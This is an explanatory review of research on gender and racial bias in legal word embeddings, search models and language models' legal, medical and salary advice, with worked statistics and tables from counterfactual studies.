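The male words average 0.1 and the female words −0.1, a gap of 0.2. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.14, so d is 1.41, a very large effect. The whole gap comes from the pronouns, so a researcher who had listed only "man" and "woman" would have found no effect. Because d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, it would still be 1.41 if all four scores were a tenth as large. A large effect size can therefore come from small differences in closeness.

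### Twelve million opinions

The largest study of American case law comes from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. For *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022) trained embeddings on over 12 million opinions from 1,949 current and historical jurisdictions, the oldest from 1650. They studied only the embeddings, not a Westlaw product.

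The first tests used Caliskan's original word lists and compared the results with those for ordinary web text. The link between men and careers was almost as strong in the opinions (1.75) as on the web (1.81). The link between European American first names and pleasant words was weaker (0.88 against 1.41) but still large.

First names are of little use for studying legal text, however, because judges seldom use them. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Bostock v. Clayton County* introduces Gerald Bostock by his full name and then calls him "Mr. Bostock". Matthews and colleagues therefore used surnames from the 2010 census whose bearers were over 90% likely to belong to one racial group, and filtered out those that are also ordinary words or place names. They ended up with 200 Hispanic, 200 Asian and Pacific Islander, and 164 African American surnames, but only 46 Native American ones, because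 the collection contains few tribal-court opinions.

They used pronouns and common nouns such as "man" and "woman" to represent sex. They added a list of judges' first names because opinions typically print the judge's full name and title. Women have received 12.3% of federal judicial appointments, so printing these names could by itself lead software to associate judging with men.

They also replaced the attribute words with new pairs of lists. One pair holds words that are positive or negative in legal writing, such as "honorable" and "meritless". Another holds words for granting and denying motions. In their results for sex, a positive number means that the male words were closer to the pleasant, positive or granting list.

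| Target words | Pleasant vs unpleasant | Positive vs negative legal | Grant vs deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female terms | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Judges' first names | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| Caliskan's first names | 0.21 | −0.20 | 0.51 |

Female words were closer to words for denial in court with all three lists, by roughly a medium effect, even though they were also closer to pleasant words with two of the lists.

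The split was wider for race. Compared with European surnames, Asian and Pacific Islander surnames were strongly associated with pleasant words but also with negative legal words. Hispanic surnames showed only a small negative effect on the pleasantness test but a large one on both legal tests. An auditor who ran only the standard pleasantness test would have found no bias against Asian and Pacific Islander surnames and little against Hispanic ones. This is a good reason to build tests from the vocabulary of the field in which the software will be used.

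The legal tests are harder to interpret. The positive legal words mostly describe people ("courteous", "industrious"), while the negative ones mostly describe arguments and rulings ("baseless", "inadmissible"). Surnames that appear mainly in losing appeals would therefore score badly even if no judge disparaged anyone. The list of words for granting includes "affirm" and the list for denying includes "vacate", but a prisoner who appeals loses if the court affirms and wins if it vacates. A name's closeness to these words also doesn't show who filed the motion.

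The test also cannot distinguish prejudice from the mix of cases, which is again the problem of unequal base rates. If Hispanic names appear often in immigration appeals, and courts reject most of those appeals, the names will end up near "denied" even if the judges ruled fairly.

The surname lists also add some noise. The 90% rule excludes names that Black and white Americans share, so the African American list contains many West African names, such as Okafor, Mensah and Diallo. It also contains ordinary words that the filters missed, such as Outing and Expose. Rare names may be a particular problem. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) reports that negative associations in embeddings predict racial hostility in a region, but only through how often the names occur.

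### Areas of law and older opinions

Matthews and colleagues used Westlaw's Key Numbers to divide the opinions into seven areas of law and repeated the tests in each. In the tests of male and female terms, the link between men and careers was large in all seven areas. The grant-versus-deny effect was significant in every area except criminal law. The contrast between positive and negative legal words was strong only in criminal and property law, and it was close to zero in the collection as a whole (0.09). A provider that tests its database only as a whole could therefore miss a problem that affects one area of law.

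Leaving out old opinions, including those from the eras of slavery and segregation, did not remove the bias from word embeddings. Researchers tested this remedy by training new embeddings on opinions from seven overlapping periods, all ending in 2020. The longest began in 1865, after the Civil War, and the shortest in 2000. African American and Hispanic surnames showed moderate to large negative effects on both legal tests in every period. The effects for positive and negative legal words shrank slightly as the older opinions were removed, but those for granting and denying hardly changed. For Asian and Pacific Islander surnames, the grant-versus-deny effect was strongest in the opinions from 2000 to 2020.

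A cut-off date therefore does not remove these associations, though it does remove some offensive language. *Pile of Law* (2022), which describes a large open collection of legal text, argues that recent legal writing contains no openly derogatory expressions about vulnerable groups. This is compatible with the Thomson Reuters result, because an embedding can place a group's names near words for losing even when the text contains no insults.

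### What other studies of judicial language found

In 2019, Rice, Rhodes and Nteta had already found racial bias in embeddings of state and federal appellate opinions, using a similar test on about a tenth as many documents. Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç (2022), in *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*, trained embeddings on legal documents and legislation from several countries, measured how gender bias varied between them, and tried to neutralise it. Results from one country's courts may not carry over to another's.

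In *Sexism in the Judiciary*, Baker Gillis (2021) studied 6.7 million American state decisions and showed that the measured gender bias depends heavily on the word lists. With Caliskan's career words and another team's gender terms, career words were closer to male terms than to female terms by only 0.03 in average similarity. This was within the ordinary variation, since the standard deviation among 20,000 common words was 0.07. When she used only some of the words, the direction reversed.

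She then built the word lists from the opinions themselves. She separated sentences about women from sentences about men and kept the 500 words most typical of one or the other. All the employment words came from the sentences about men, and all the family words from those about women. With these lists, employment leaned towards men by 0.19 and family towards women by 0.22, both more than two standard deviations from the average word. Software that grouped the words automatically also produced categories she had not considered, which linked women with demeaning sexual terms and men with violence. Some of this consistency follows from the method, since she chose words that were more typical of one gender and then measured their association with gender in the same text. Still, her lists reflect these courts' language better than a list borrowed from psychology does.

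Baker Gillis's results over time seem to contradict those of Matthews and colleagues. In her five-year slices, employment words were more closely associated with men until about 1980, after which the gap hovered around zero. Matthews and colleagues found a link between men and careers in every period, including 2000 to 2020. The two studies used different courts, words and scales. Baker Gillis reported the raw gap in similarity, while Matthews and colleagues divided the gap by the standard deviation to get an effect size. As the four-word example showed, a raw gap can shrink almost to nothing while the effect size stays large, so both studies could be right. Running both measures on the same recent opinions would show whether the scale explains the difference.

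Baker Gillis also cites Ash, Chen and Ornaghi, who found that opinions by female and younger judges tend to show less gender bias than those by older men. This suggests that the associations come partly from the judges, not only from the kinds of cases that reach court.

Counting words about race gives weaker evidence of bias. *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries* (2023) took race-related keywords from the Thomson Reuters study and counted them in Indian and British judgments, in experts' summaries and in summaries written by models. For the British judgments, some models built for law used slightly more words related to Black people than to white people. But a summary of a discrimination claim ought to mention race, and leaving it out might be the worse error. *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (2025) likewise cautions that the presence of such descriptors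 alone does not make a language model biased.

### Does a biased embedding make a biased product?

Matthews and colleagues described how an application might cause harm, though they did not test any. In their example, a litigation analytics tool uses opinions to record who won each motion, and its embeddings place some surnames near words for denial. In a court where many litigants have those surnames, the tool might miss successful motions and so discourage lawyers from filing new ones.

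This story assumes that bias in an embedding carries over into the software that uses it. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained embeddings on Wikipedia and on tweets, then raised or lowered the bias in them. They put each version into software that either detects hate speech or works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", for example, "he" is the physician. The software is biased if it does worse on such sentences when "he" is replaced with "she".

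If the assumption were correct, the association scores and the errors would have risen and fallen together. They did so moderately for pronouns with one common type of embedding. In most other conditions, across English and Spanish, they were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that developers should test the application directly.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the comparison was often unfair. The association test might measure whether men were closer to mathematics and women to the arts, while the pronoun task concerned doctors and secretaries. Katô and Miyao repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings, drawing the test's word lists from the task. For pronouns, the correlation was near zero with Caliskan's lists but between 0.83 and 0.91 with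 the matched lists. For hate speech, even the matched lists gave little or no correlation. They also warned against using the association test instead of testing the software. When the association score was zero, the pronoun software was still more accurate on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They suggest that the results differ because resolving a pronoun depends on the words the test compares, while a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. Legal software does both kinds of work. Deciding which party "she" refers to is a pronoun task, so a matched association test might predict errors there. Predicting a ruling from a whole brief looks more like the hate-speech task, where the scores predicted very little. On this evidence, the Thomson Reuters effect sizes are a good reason to test a product directly, but they can't replace that testing.

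### The embeddings that search engines use now

The studies of judicial language represented each word with one fixed list of numbers. The text-embedding models in newer search engines represent whole passages and take each word's context into account. In *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that popular text-embedding models also link professions to gender. Nurses and homemakers tended to be closer to female terms, and chief executives closer to male ones. For other jobs, the size and even the direction of the link varied with the model and the wording, so a result for one provider's model is weak evidence about another's.

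These models also retain a great deal of information about people. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes a test on university admissions files. The researchers left gender out of the structured data and used a commercial OpenAI model to embed the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts. A simple statistical model could then tell a man's file from a woman's in 99.6% of pairs. This is unsurprising, as recommendation letters normally contain pronouns, but it shows that deleting the protected attribute achieves little when software reads the full text, as a motion predictor would.

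Names have a surprisingly strong effect on the similarity scores models give to texts. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) compared three very short stories. Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it in the first, Jelani does the same in the second, and Alejandro tracks the bird and eats it in the third. Of 14 models, 13 scored the two Alejandro stories as more similar than the two in which the bird is fed. They also swapped the names of people and countries in film and book summaries. The average similarity between versions was only about 0.68 to 0.89, where 1 would mean no change. A lawyer who searches using her client's story might therefore get cases about people with similar names ahead of cases with similar facts. This would be a social bias only if it systematically favoured or harmed a group, which their experiment did not test.

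Rankings give more direct evidence. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, tested 11 models on searches for freelancers. They paired each sampled profile with a copy that differed only in masculine or feminine wording. For project descriptions in English, the swap never changed whether a profile reached the top ten and moved profiles by less than half a place on average. In French, Spanish and German, where job titles and adjectives also change form, the effect was often large. In one widely used model, the swap moved French profiles by an average of 525 places, and the masculine version nearly always ranked higher. Most of these moves happened far down the list, but when either version of a French profile made the top ten, both did only 20% of the time.

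The English result is reassuring about pronouns, but the test left out names. The other languages matter for legal research because Swiss and Canadian courts publish in some of them. The large shifts are partly avoidable. The model that ranked freelancers most accurately showed little overall preference for either sex, although individual profiles still moved by more than 100 places on average in French.

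*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) examines where such differences arise inside five search models. The study used 118 web queries and documents that differed only in male, female or neutral wording. The researchers copied internal values from the processing of one version into that of another to see which parts of the model changed the relevance score. The gender signal was already present in the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the model considers its context. It then passed through a few later components that also match documents to the words of the query. Research on single-word embeddings is therefore still relevant to modern search. The bias is also harder to remove, because suppressing the gender signal in components that are also used for matching could make the search less accurate.

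Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured how strongly a search's preferences affect the answers in retrieval-augmented generation. Their questions had correct answers of either sex, such as one asking for a famous athlete. They retrained a small embedding model into versions that favoured documents about men or about women to different degrees, and connected 20 of these to six language models. The results fitted a straight line:

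R = s × E + L + ε

R is how far the final answers lean towards one sex, E is the lean of the retrieved documents, and L is the lean of the language model when it answers without documents. The sensitivity s is how strongly a change in retrieval affects the answers, and ε covers other influences, such as irrelevant documents. All six models were highly sensitive to the sex of the people in the retrieved documents, but less sensitive, to varying degrees, on political questions. Under this formula, a neutral search (E = 0) does not guarantee neutral answers, because the language model's own lean remains.

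In this experiment, E came from the documents the search returned, not from an association test. The experiment therefore connects biased retrieval to biased answers, but does not show whether the associations in judicial language bias retrieval.

Retrieved text can also introduce stereotypes that the language model did not show before. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tested models using document collections with controlled amounts of stereotyped content in English, Japanese and Chinese. The answers often amplified the stereotypes, even when the model had shown little bias on its own. A closed collection of court opinions might therefore add stereotypes to a legal assistant's answers. But the effect could well be weaker in law, because Zhang and colleagues chose documents for their stereotypes and modern judges seldom state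 theirs so openly.

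## Controlled tests of language models on legal and professional questions

A stereotype in a model's embeddings may never affect the answers a lawyer reads, so researchers test the answers directly. In a counterfactual test, they change only a signal of group membership in the prompt, such as a name, and compare the answers.

### From résumé audits to legal prompts

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) trace controlled tests for bias to the civil rights movement, when investigators sent pairs of similar people to apply for the same home or job and compared how they fared. In a 2004 study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan used résumés instead of people. They answered job advertisements and varied only the applicant's name, so any consistent difference in the employers' replies had to come from the name.

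Language models suit this design because a researcher can ask the same question hundreds of times in fresh sessions. Suppose she sends a model this prompt: "My client, Emily Becker, broke her wrist on a supermarket's wet floor and missed six weeks of work. How much should I ask for in settlement? Reply only with a number in US dollars." She then sends the same prompt with the client's name changed to Lakisha Washington.

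She runs each prompt 100 times. The answers average $52,000 for Becker and $48,000 for Washington, and in both sets the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary from run to run, is $10,000. The gap is $4,000. Its standard error, which measures how far chance alone might move the gap, combines the two standard deviations s with the numbers of runs n:

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) = √(10,000²/100 + 10,000²/100) ≈ $1,414

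The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about $1,200 to $6,800. Since the interval excludes zero, random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. But the gap may not be due to race, because two names can also differ in how common they are or what social class they suggest. Researchers therefore use many names for each group.

Yes-or-no answers need a different calculation. Suppose the researcher takes 200 client files, makes two versions of each, and asks whether the firm should accept the case. In 24 files the model says yes only to the version with the white-sounding name, and in 10 only to the version with the Black-sounding name. The name changed the answer in 34 files, or 17%, and the net lean is 14 files, or 7 percentage points. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of switch:

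(24 − 10)² / (24 + 10) ≈ 5.8

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so this imbalance is statistically significant. If the switches had split 17 to 17, the name would still have changed 17% of the answers, but neither group would have been favored. Some answers would also switch if the researcher ran the same prompt twice.

### The user, the client and the people in the file

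Discussions of biased models often don't distinguish between three situations. In the first, the user belongs to the group affected by the bias, and the model picks this up from what she says about herself, a saved profile or the way she writes. In the second, the user is a professional whose client belongs to the group. In the third, a member of the group appears in the documents, for example as an opponent or witness in a file that the lawyer uploads or the service retrieves.

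A biased estimate can hurt the person who asked for it or someone else. Suppose a model undervalues Lakisha Washington's claim against a supermarket for a wrist injury. If her own lawyer relies on the figure, she loses money. If the supermarket's lawyer asks how much to offer her, the low figure still hurts her but helps the lawyer who asked.

Lawyers at work mostly face the second and third situations. The first matters more to people who ask a chatbot because they have no lawyer, though the way a lawyer writes could also affect the answers she gets.

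### Advice about a named person

Salinas and colleagues asked language models, mainly a November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, for advice about a person named in the question. They wrote 42 prompt templates about purchases, chess, elections, sports and hiring, and filled each with 40 names, ten for each combination of race and sex. They ran each resulting prompt 100 times and collected 168,000 answers, nearly all of them single numbers.

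Each task had three versions. The first gave almost no facts, the second added a description, such as a bicycle's model and year, and the third also added a number that could serve as an anchor, such as the bicycle's list value. The average opening offers for a seller's bicycle and a newly hired lawyer's salary show the effect of the added information.

| Task and facts given | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
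|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, no details | $226 | $86 | $81 | $61 |
| Bicycle, with model and year | $351 | $340 | $332 | $336 |
| Bicycle, also with a $500 list value | $396 | $394 | $394 | $393 |
| Lawyer, no details | $82,485 | $83,950 | $79,785 | $79,375 |
| Lawyer, with age and experience | $71,715 | $70,085 | $66,960 | $64,370 |
| Lawyer, also with a prior salary of $128,000 | $128,785 | $129,195 | $129,460 | $129,730 |

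When the prompt gave no details, GPT-4 suggested offering a white man nearly four times as much for his bicycle as a Black woman. Adding the bicycle's list value to the prompt nearly eliminated the difference. For a lawyer's salary, adding age and experience more than doubled the gap between the amounts suggested for white men and Black women, from about $3,100 to about $7,300. Adding the lawyer's prior salary then produced a small gap in favor of Black women.

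Adding details about a house also widened the racial gap in purchase offers. When the prompt said only that the user wanted to buy a house, the average offers to Black and white sellers differed by about $3,000, which was within the range of chance. When the prompt gave the house's size, age and city, the gap grew to nearly $27,000 in favour of white sellers. In some answers, the model explained that it assumed the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. Adding a $500,000 valuation to the prompt reduced the gap to less than $300.

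Numerical anchors reduced bias in most of the tasks but not all. GPT-4 gave Black and white candidates for Chicago city council the same 43% chance of winning. When the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the estimates rose to 45% for Black candidates and 52% for white ones. A number seems to help when it nearly determines the answer, as a list price does. With campaign funds, the model still has to estimate how voters will react. A settlement demand probably falls somewhere between the two, because it combines known amounts, such as medical bills and lost wages, with compensation for pain, which the model has to estimate.

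The results were less favourable to Black people and women in most scenarios. The consistent exception was basketball, where GPT-4 ranked Black players higher. Five other models gave broadly similar results, although GPT-4o's bicycle offers showed a smaller gap, at $181 for white sellers and $150 for Black sellers. Salinas and colleagues also checked each name individually and found that a few outliers did not explain the worse results for Black-sounding names. They acknowledge that other hiring audits found no racial gap, or one that favoured minorities.

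The legal meaning of the gaps is less clear. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule burdens one group without good reason. Salinas and colleagues see their results as possible evidence of disparate impact, because the prompts varied names and never mentioned race. This seems sensible, but whether a gap is justified still depends on the task.

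Tests in medicine more closely resemble a professional asking about a client. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested what models recommend for patients from different groups. The version published in 2025, as summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, used 1,000 emergency-department cases. Each case had 32 variants that differed only in social details about the patient. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

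The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often. They suggested advanced imaging, such as CT scans, more often for high-income patients. The pattern appeared in all nine models, and clinical guidelines did not support the differences.

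These results are harder to rank than salaries, because more medical care is not always better. A psychiatric referral does not help a patient who came in with a sprained ankle. Legal tests can have the same problem. If a model advises one group of clients to sue more often, that advice may give their claims due weight, or it may lead them into expensive cases that they will lose.

### Advice to a user who belongs to the group

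Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested the first situation without stating who the user was. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from a public dataset that included the participants' self-reported sex, age, ethnicity and other details. They placed each conversation before a new question, as though the same person were asking it next, and gave both to two open models, Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

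The researchers asked the models roughly 100 questions in each of five fields: law, medicine, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. In one legal question, a user in Boston asked whether police could lawfully detain her for refusing to answer questions. The models had to answer yes or no to all but the salary questions, and the researchers recorded the probability of each word. The user's identity should not have affected any of the answers.

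They used two measures, which resemble the two counts in the example of the 200 files. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a model's answers differed significantly between groups. Bias is a consistent difference between groups, in the same direction, across all the questions in a field. In law, a model was biased if it more often gave one group the answer that favoured the user against an employer, landlord or other opponent.

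In some fields, the models changed their answers to more than half of the questions when the user was Black instead of white, or female instead of male. The direction of the bias was much less consistent in the legal answers. Qwen3 gave favourable answers more often to Black users than to white users, and less often to users of mixed ethnicity. Llama3 showed no ethnic bias but favoured women and non-binary users over men. Across all the groups, the two models tended to be biased in opposite directions on legal questions, so a lawyer could not correct for the bias without knowing which model her software used.

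The results in other fields were more consistent. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits, although the eligibility rules did not depend on sex. Both advised most non-white groups to seek medical attention more often, and Omar and colleagues found roughly the same for Black patients. Both recommended lower starting salaries to non-white users, but the largest average gap was just over $400.

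The differences between ethnic groups on legal questions were also small. If the model was evenly split on a question, the charted differences would change the probability of an answer by about one percentage point. Each question was tested in thousands of conversations, so even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The researchers deliberately chose legal and medical questions on which the models were uncertain, so the sensitivity figures probably overstate how often an ordinary question would get a different answer.

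It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the way people talk. Some participants may have stated their identity outright, and many had been asked to discuss their values or a controversial subject, so the models could respond to opinions as well as style. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results are a poor guide to how a model treats Black Americans who ask about American law. Kearney and colleagues measured whether answers were consistent between groups, not whether they were correct, and a favourable answer can do harm if it is wrong. For example, a tenant may be evicted if a model wrongly tells her that she can withhold her rent.

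In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) used prompts in which users stated an identity outright, such as being female or Hispanic, and asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. The jobs were in five fields, including law. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times on four models and compared the groups in pairs. The recommended salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 pairs, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The models often recommended much lower salaries for women than for men.

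The same models showed almost no bias on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between identities were significant, even before the researchers corrected for the number of tests. This result isn't fully comparable with the others, because on the knowledge test the researchers assigned the identity to the model instead of the user. But when they asked the models to grade a user's answers, several accepted the same answer more often from a woman than from a man, even when it was wrong.

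The results of a bias test therefore depend heavily on the kind of task. A provider could show that its model scores equally well on bar-exam questions whatever identity the prompt contains, and the same model might still give unequal advice about money. A capable model has little room to draw on stereotypes when a multiple-choice question has one right answer, but it has plenty when it recommends how much to demand in a settlement.

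### Parties in a case file

The largest legal test, reported in *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), changed details in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. It covered 65 characteristics that should not affect a sentence. Some described the defendant or victim, such as sex, religion or wealth. Others described the lawyers, the judge or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. The characteristics had 161 possible values in all, which produced 177,100 versions of the facts. The researchers left out cases where the law makes the characteristic being tested relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in bribery cases.

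Researchers told 16 models to act as a judge and give a sentence in months. The main analysis covered 15 of the models and used a temperature of zero, which minimizes randomness in their choice of words. The researchers measured three different things that are often all called "bias."

Inconsistency is how often the sentence changes at all when a characteristic changes. If p is the share of files in which this happens for one characteristic, and w is a weight for the number of files tested, then:

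Inconsistency = Σ(w × p) / Σw

The share of sentences that changed after an irrelevant detail was edited ranged from 7.5% for one model to 58.8% for another, with a median of about 17%. At a temperature of 1, which allows more randomness, the share ranged from 28% to 84%. A lawyer who uploads a file twice with an irrelevant detail changed should therefore expect different sentences fairly often. However, these figures include changes that would have happened without the edit, and they don't show that the changes disadvantage anyone.

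Bias is a consistent push in one direction. Hu and colleagues estimated it with a regression, a statistical model that separates the effect of the characteristic from everything else about the case:

ln(sentence) = γ + α × characteristic + β(file) + ε

The logarithm, ln, turns differences into percentages, γ is a constant, and ε is what remains unexplained. The researchers added one month to each sentence because zero has no logarithm. Each file gets its own β, so the regression compares a burglary only with other versions of the same burglary. The coefficient α is the effect of the characteristic. For the Chinese model GLM 4, α was −0.028 when the defendant was a woman instead of a man, so her sentence was about 2.8% shorter, or less than two months off a five-year sentence. For a defendant with no savings, compared with one who had a million yuan, α was −0.055, or about three months off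 the same sentence.

The researchers tested 96 values of these characteristics against reference values, so at the 10% significance level, chance alone should produce about ten significant results per model. The 15 models had between 12 and 39, and for 14 of them the count was too high for chance to be a likely explanation. This calculation assumes the tests are independent, which they probably aren't, since they reuse the same judgments.

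The count also combines very different kinds of characteristics. Two of the most influential were the level of the court and whether the authorities had restricted the defendant's freedom before trial. Higher courts hear more serious cases, so a model may treat the level of the court as evidence of how serious the crime was. This would be a mistake, since the facts of the crime are in the file, but it is not a social bias. Demographic characteristics, however, had significant effects more often than the others. The models were generally more lenient to women where the defendant's sex mattered, and tended to be harsher on people registered elsewhere where household registration mattered. Hu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similar patterns in court decisions.

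The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, is whether a model's predictions are further from the real sentence for one group than for another. In an invented example from Hu and colleagues, the real sentence is 150 months for both a man and a woman, and the model predicts 100 for him and 200 for her. The model is biased, but its inaccuracy is balanced because it is 50 months off in both cases. If it predicted 150 for him and 200 for her, it would show both bias and imbalanced inaccuracy. At least 13 of the 15 models clearly showed more imbalance than chance would explain.

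This measure depends on real sentences being a suitable standard, which raises the same problem of label bias as the COMPAS dispute. Also, the court sentenced only the original defendant, so nobody knows what sentence it would have given the altered one.

The models were also very poor at predicting sentences. Their average error was about 65 months, and they were usually too harsh. Predictions this inaccurate wouldn't be useful to lawyers, so the results are weak evidence of how biased a useful predictor would be. The more accurate models in the study had more statistically significant biases, which is some reason for concern. This may be partly a measurement effect, since small biases are harder to detect in a model that answers erratically. For the same reason, finding fewer biases at a temperature of 1 doesn't mean that adding randomness makes a model fairer.

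The added sentences could be artificial. Chinese judgments don't report that the presiding judge has no savings, and a model may take such a sentence as a hint that the fact is important. For *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) wrote a more natural case, a realistic Czech divorce, and asked four models how the parents should divide the care of their children. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other.

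The neutral version is important because Eve and Adam differ in more than name. Eve took parental leave and earns less, and either fact might affect custody. Parent2 has the same history as Eve, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the names better than comparing Eve with Adam.

Each prompt also gave one parent one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking, violence or moving the children to Prague without consent. The study ran each combination 20 times and produced 2,494 usable answers. The next table shows the average share of care, in percent, that each model gave to the parent with the problem. The last column subtracts the neutral gap between the parents from the gap between Eve and Adam, which leaves the part associated with the names, in percentage points.

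| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Advantage to Eve from names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 0 |

Subtracting the gap found with neutral labels makes a large difference in some cases. When Adam moved the children to Prague, Claude gave him 29% of the care, and when Eve did, it gave her 70%, a gap of 41 points. With neutral labels, it gave Parent1 34% and Parent2 65% for the same move, a gap of 31 points. The name effect is therefore about 10 points, and the rest of the gap probably reflects who had stayed at home with the children.

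Claude's most striking figures are somewhat suspect. It gave Eve 68% of the care and Parent2 30% when Eve was violent towards her partner, and 60% and 38% when she controlled the children's social contacts. Eve's shares are close to those the other parent got in the neutral version, 70% and 62%, so the model, or the script that read its answers, may have swapped the two parents' percentages. When Eve repeatedly hurt the children, her average share was 67%, but individual answers varied enormously. The researchers did not keep the full text of successful answers, so nobody can check for a mix-up. Without these three cases, Claude's name effect falls from 15 points to about 2.

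Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and report no significance tests, so three of the models may favour mothers somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Czech law is neutral between the parents, but courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. Favouring mothers might therefore be reasonable when forecasting a ruling, but not when advising on what the law requires.

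### How close the tests come to professional use

The studies differ in whose identity they changed, so their results apply to different kinds of work.

| Study | Whose identity changed | Nearest professional use |
|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | A person named in the question | Advice about a client or an opponent |
| Omar and colleagues | The patient | A doctor's question about a patient |
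| Kearney and colleagues | The user | A lawyer's question that follows her earlier chats |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | The user, in the salary test | A lawyer's question about her own pay |
| Hu and colleagues | People in a criminal file, including the judge | Predicting a sentence from an uploaded file |
| Harašta and colleagues | The parents in a divorce | Assessing a custody dispute |

None of the legal tests exactly covers the most common case, in which a lawyer describes her client and asks for advice on the client's behalf. Salinas and colleagues come close, but the named person in their purchase prompts is on the other side of the deal, which is more like an insurer's lawyer deciding how much to offer a claimant. Harašta and colleagues describe both parents without saying which one the user represents, and a model might answer differently if the prompt included this. No one tested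 prompts that combine the client's style of writing with the lawyer's own question, as when a lawyer pastes in her client's emails.

All six studies tested language models on their own, not commercial legal or medical products. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* described hospital trials as a next step for Omar's team. Hu and colleagues left retrieval for future work, and Harašta and colleagues omitted it because they were interested in laypeople who use ordinary chatbots. A legal research service would add retrieved cases and its own hidden instructions. Retrieved cases might reduce bias if they include comparable awards, which could work like the bicycle's list price. They might also increase bias, since stereotypes in retrieved documents can carry over into answers.

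The models are also older or smaller than the best ones available now. Hu and colleagues found that newer models were no fairer than older ones, but the models they tested were all released within about a year of each other, so this is weak evidence about later generations.

Most of the prompts also allowed only a number or a single word as an answer, which makes answers easy to compare but prevents the model from showing its reasoning. Lawyers usually want that reasoning, and one who asked GPT-4 to explain its offer for the house might have seen the assumption about the seller's neighbourhood and rejected it.

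## How far controlled tests can be trusted

Most of the counterfactual tests of advice and case files found differences between groups, but several published in 2026 found none, or small differences in favour of Black people. Part of the disagreement comes from researchers' choices about how to signal group membership, ask the question and allow for the model's randomness, each of which can change the result.

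### Names, dialects and other cues

A cue is the signal of group membership that a test changes. Researchers who use only names as cues assume that a dialect or an explicit statement of group membership would lead to the same conclusion. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) checked this assumption with 14.8 million prompts. The study took 501 questions about health, salaries and law from Kearney and colleagues' collection and created more versions of them by varying symptoms, jobs and cities. In one legal question, a user in Hanover, New Hampshire, works over 40 hours a week without overtime pay and asks whether the employer is breaking the law.

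The prompts signalled the user's race in four ways. Some began with a saved note giving the user's first name, some with a note stating the user's race, and some with a real person's earlier conversations with a chatbot. In the rest, a model had rewritten the question in African American Vernacular English. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered the prompts.

The researchers measured how far each cue shifted the answer to each question, compared with the answer given without a cue. They then correlated these shifts between pairs of cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues shifted the answers in exactly the same pattern.

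| Cues compared, for users of the same race | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The correlation was 0.98 when the race changed but the kind of cue stayed the same, and 0.66 when the kind of cue changed but the race stayed the same. The way a prompt signalled race therefore affected the answers more than which race it signalled.

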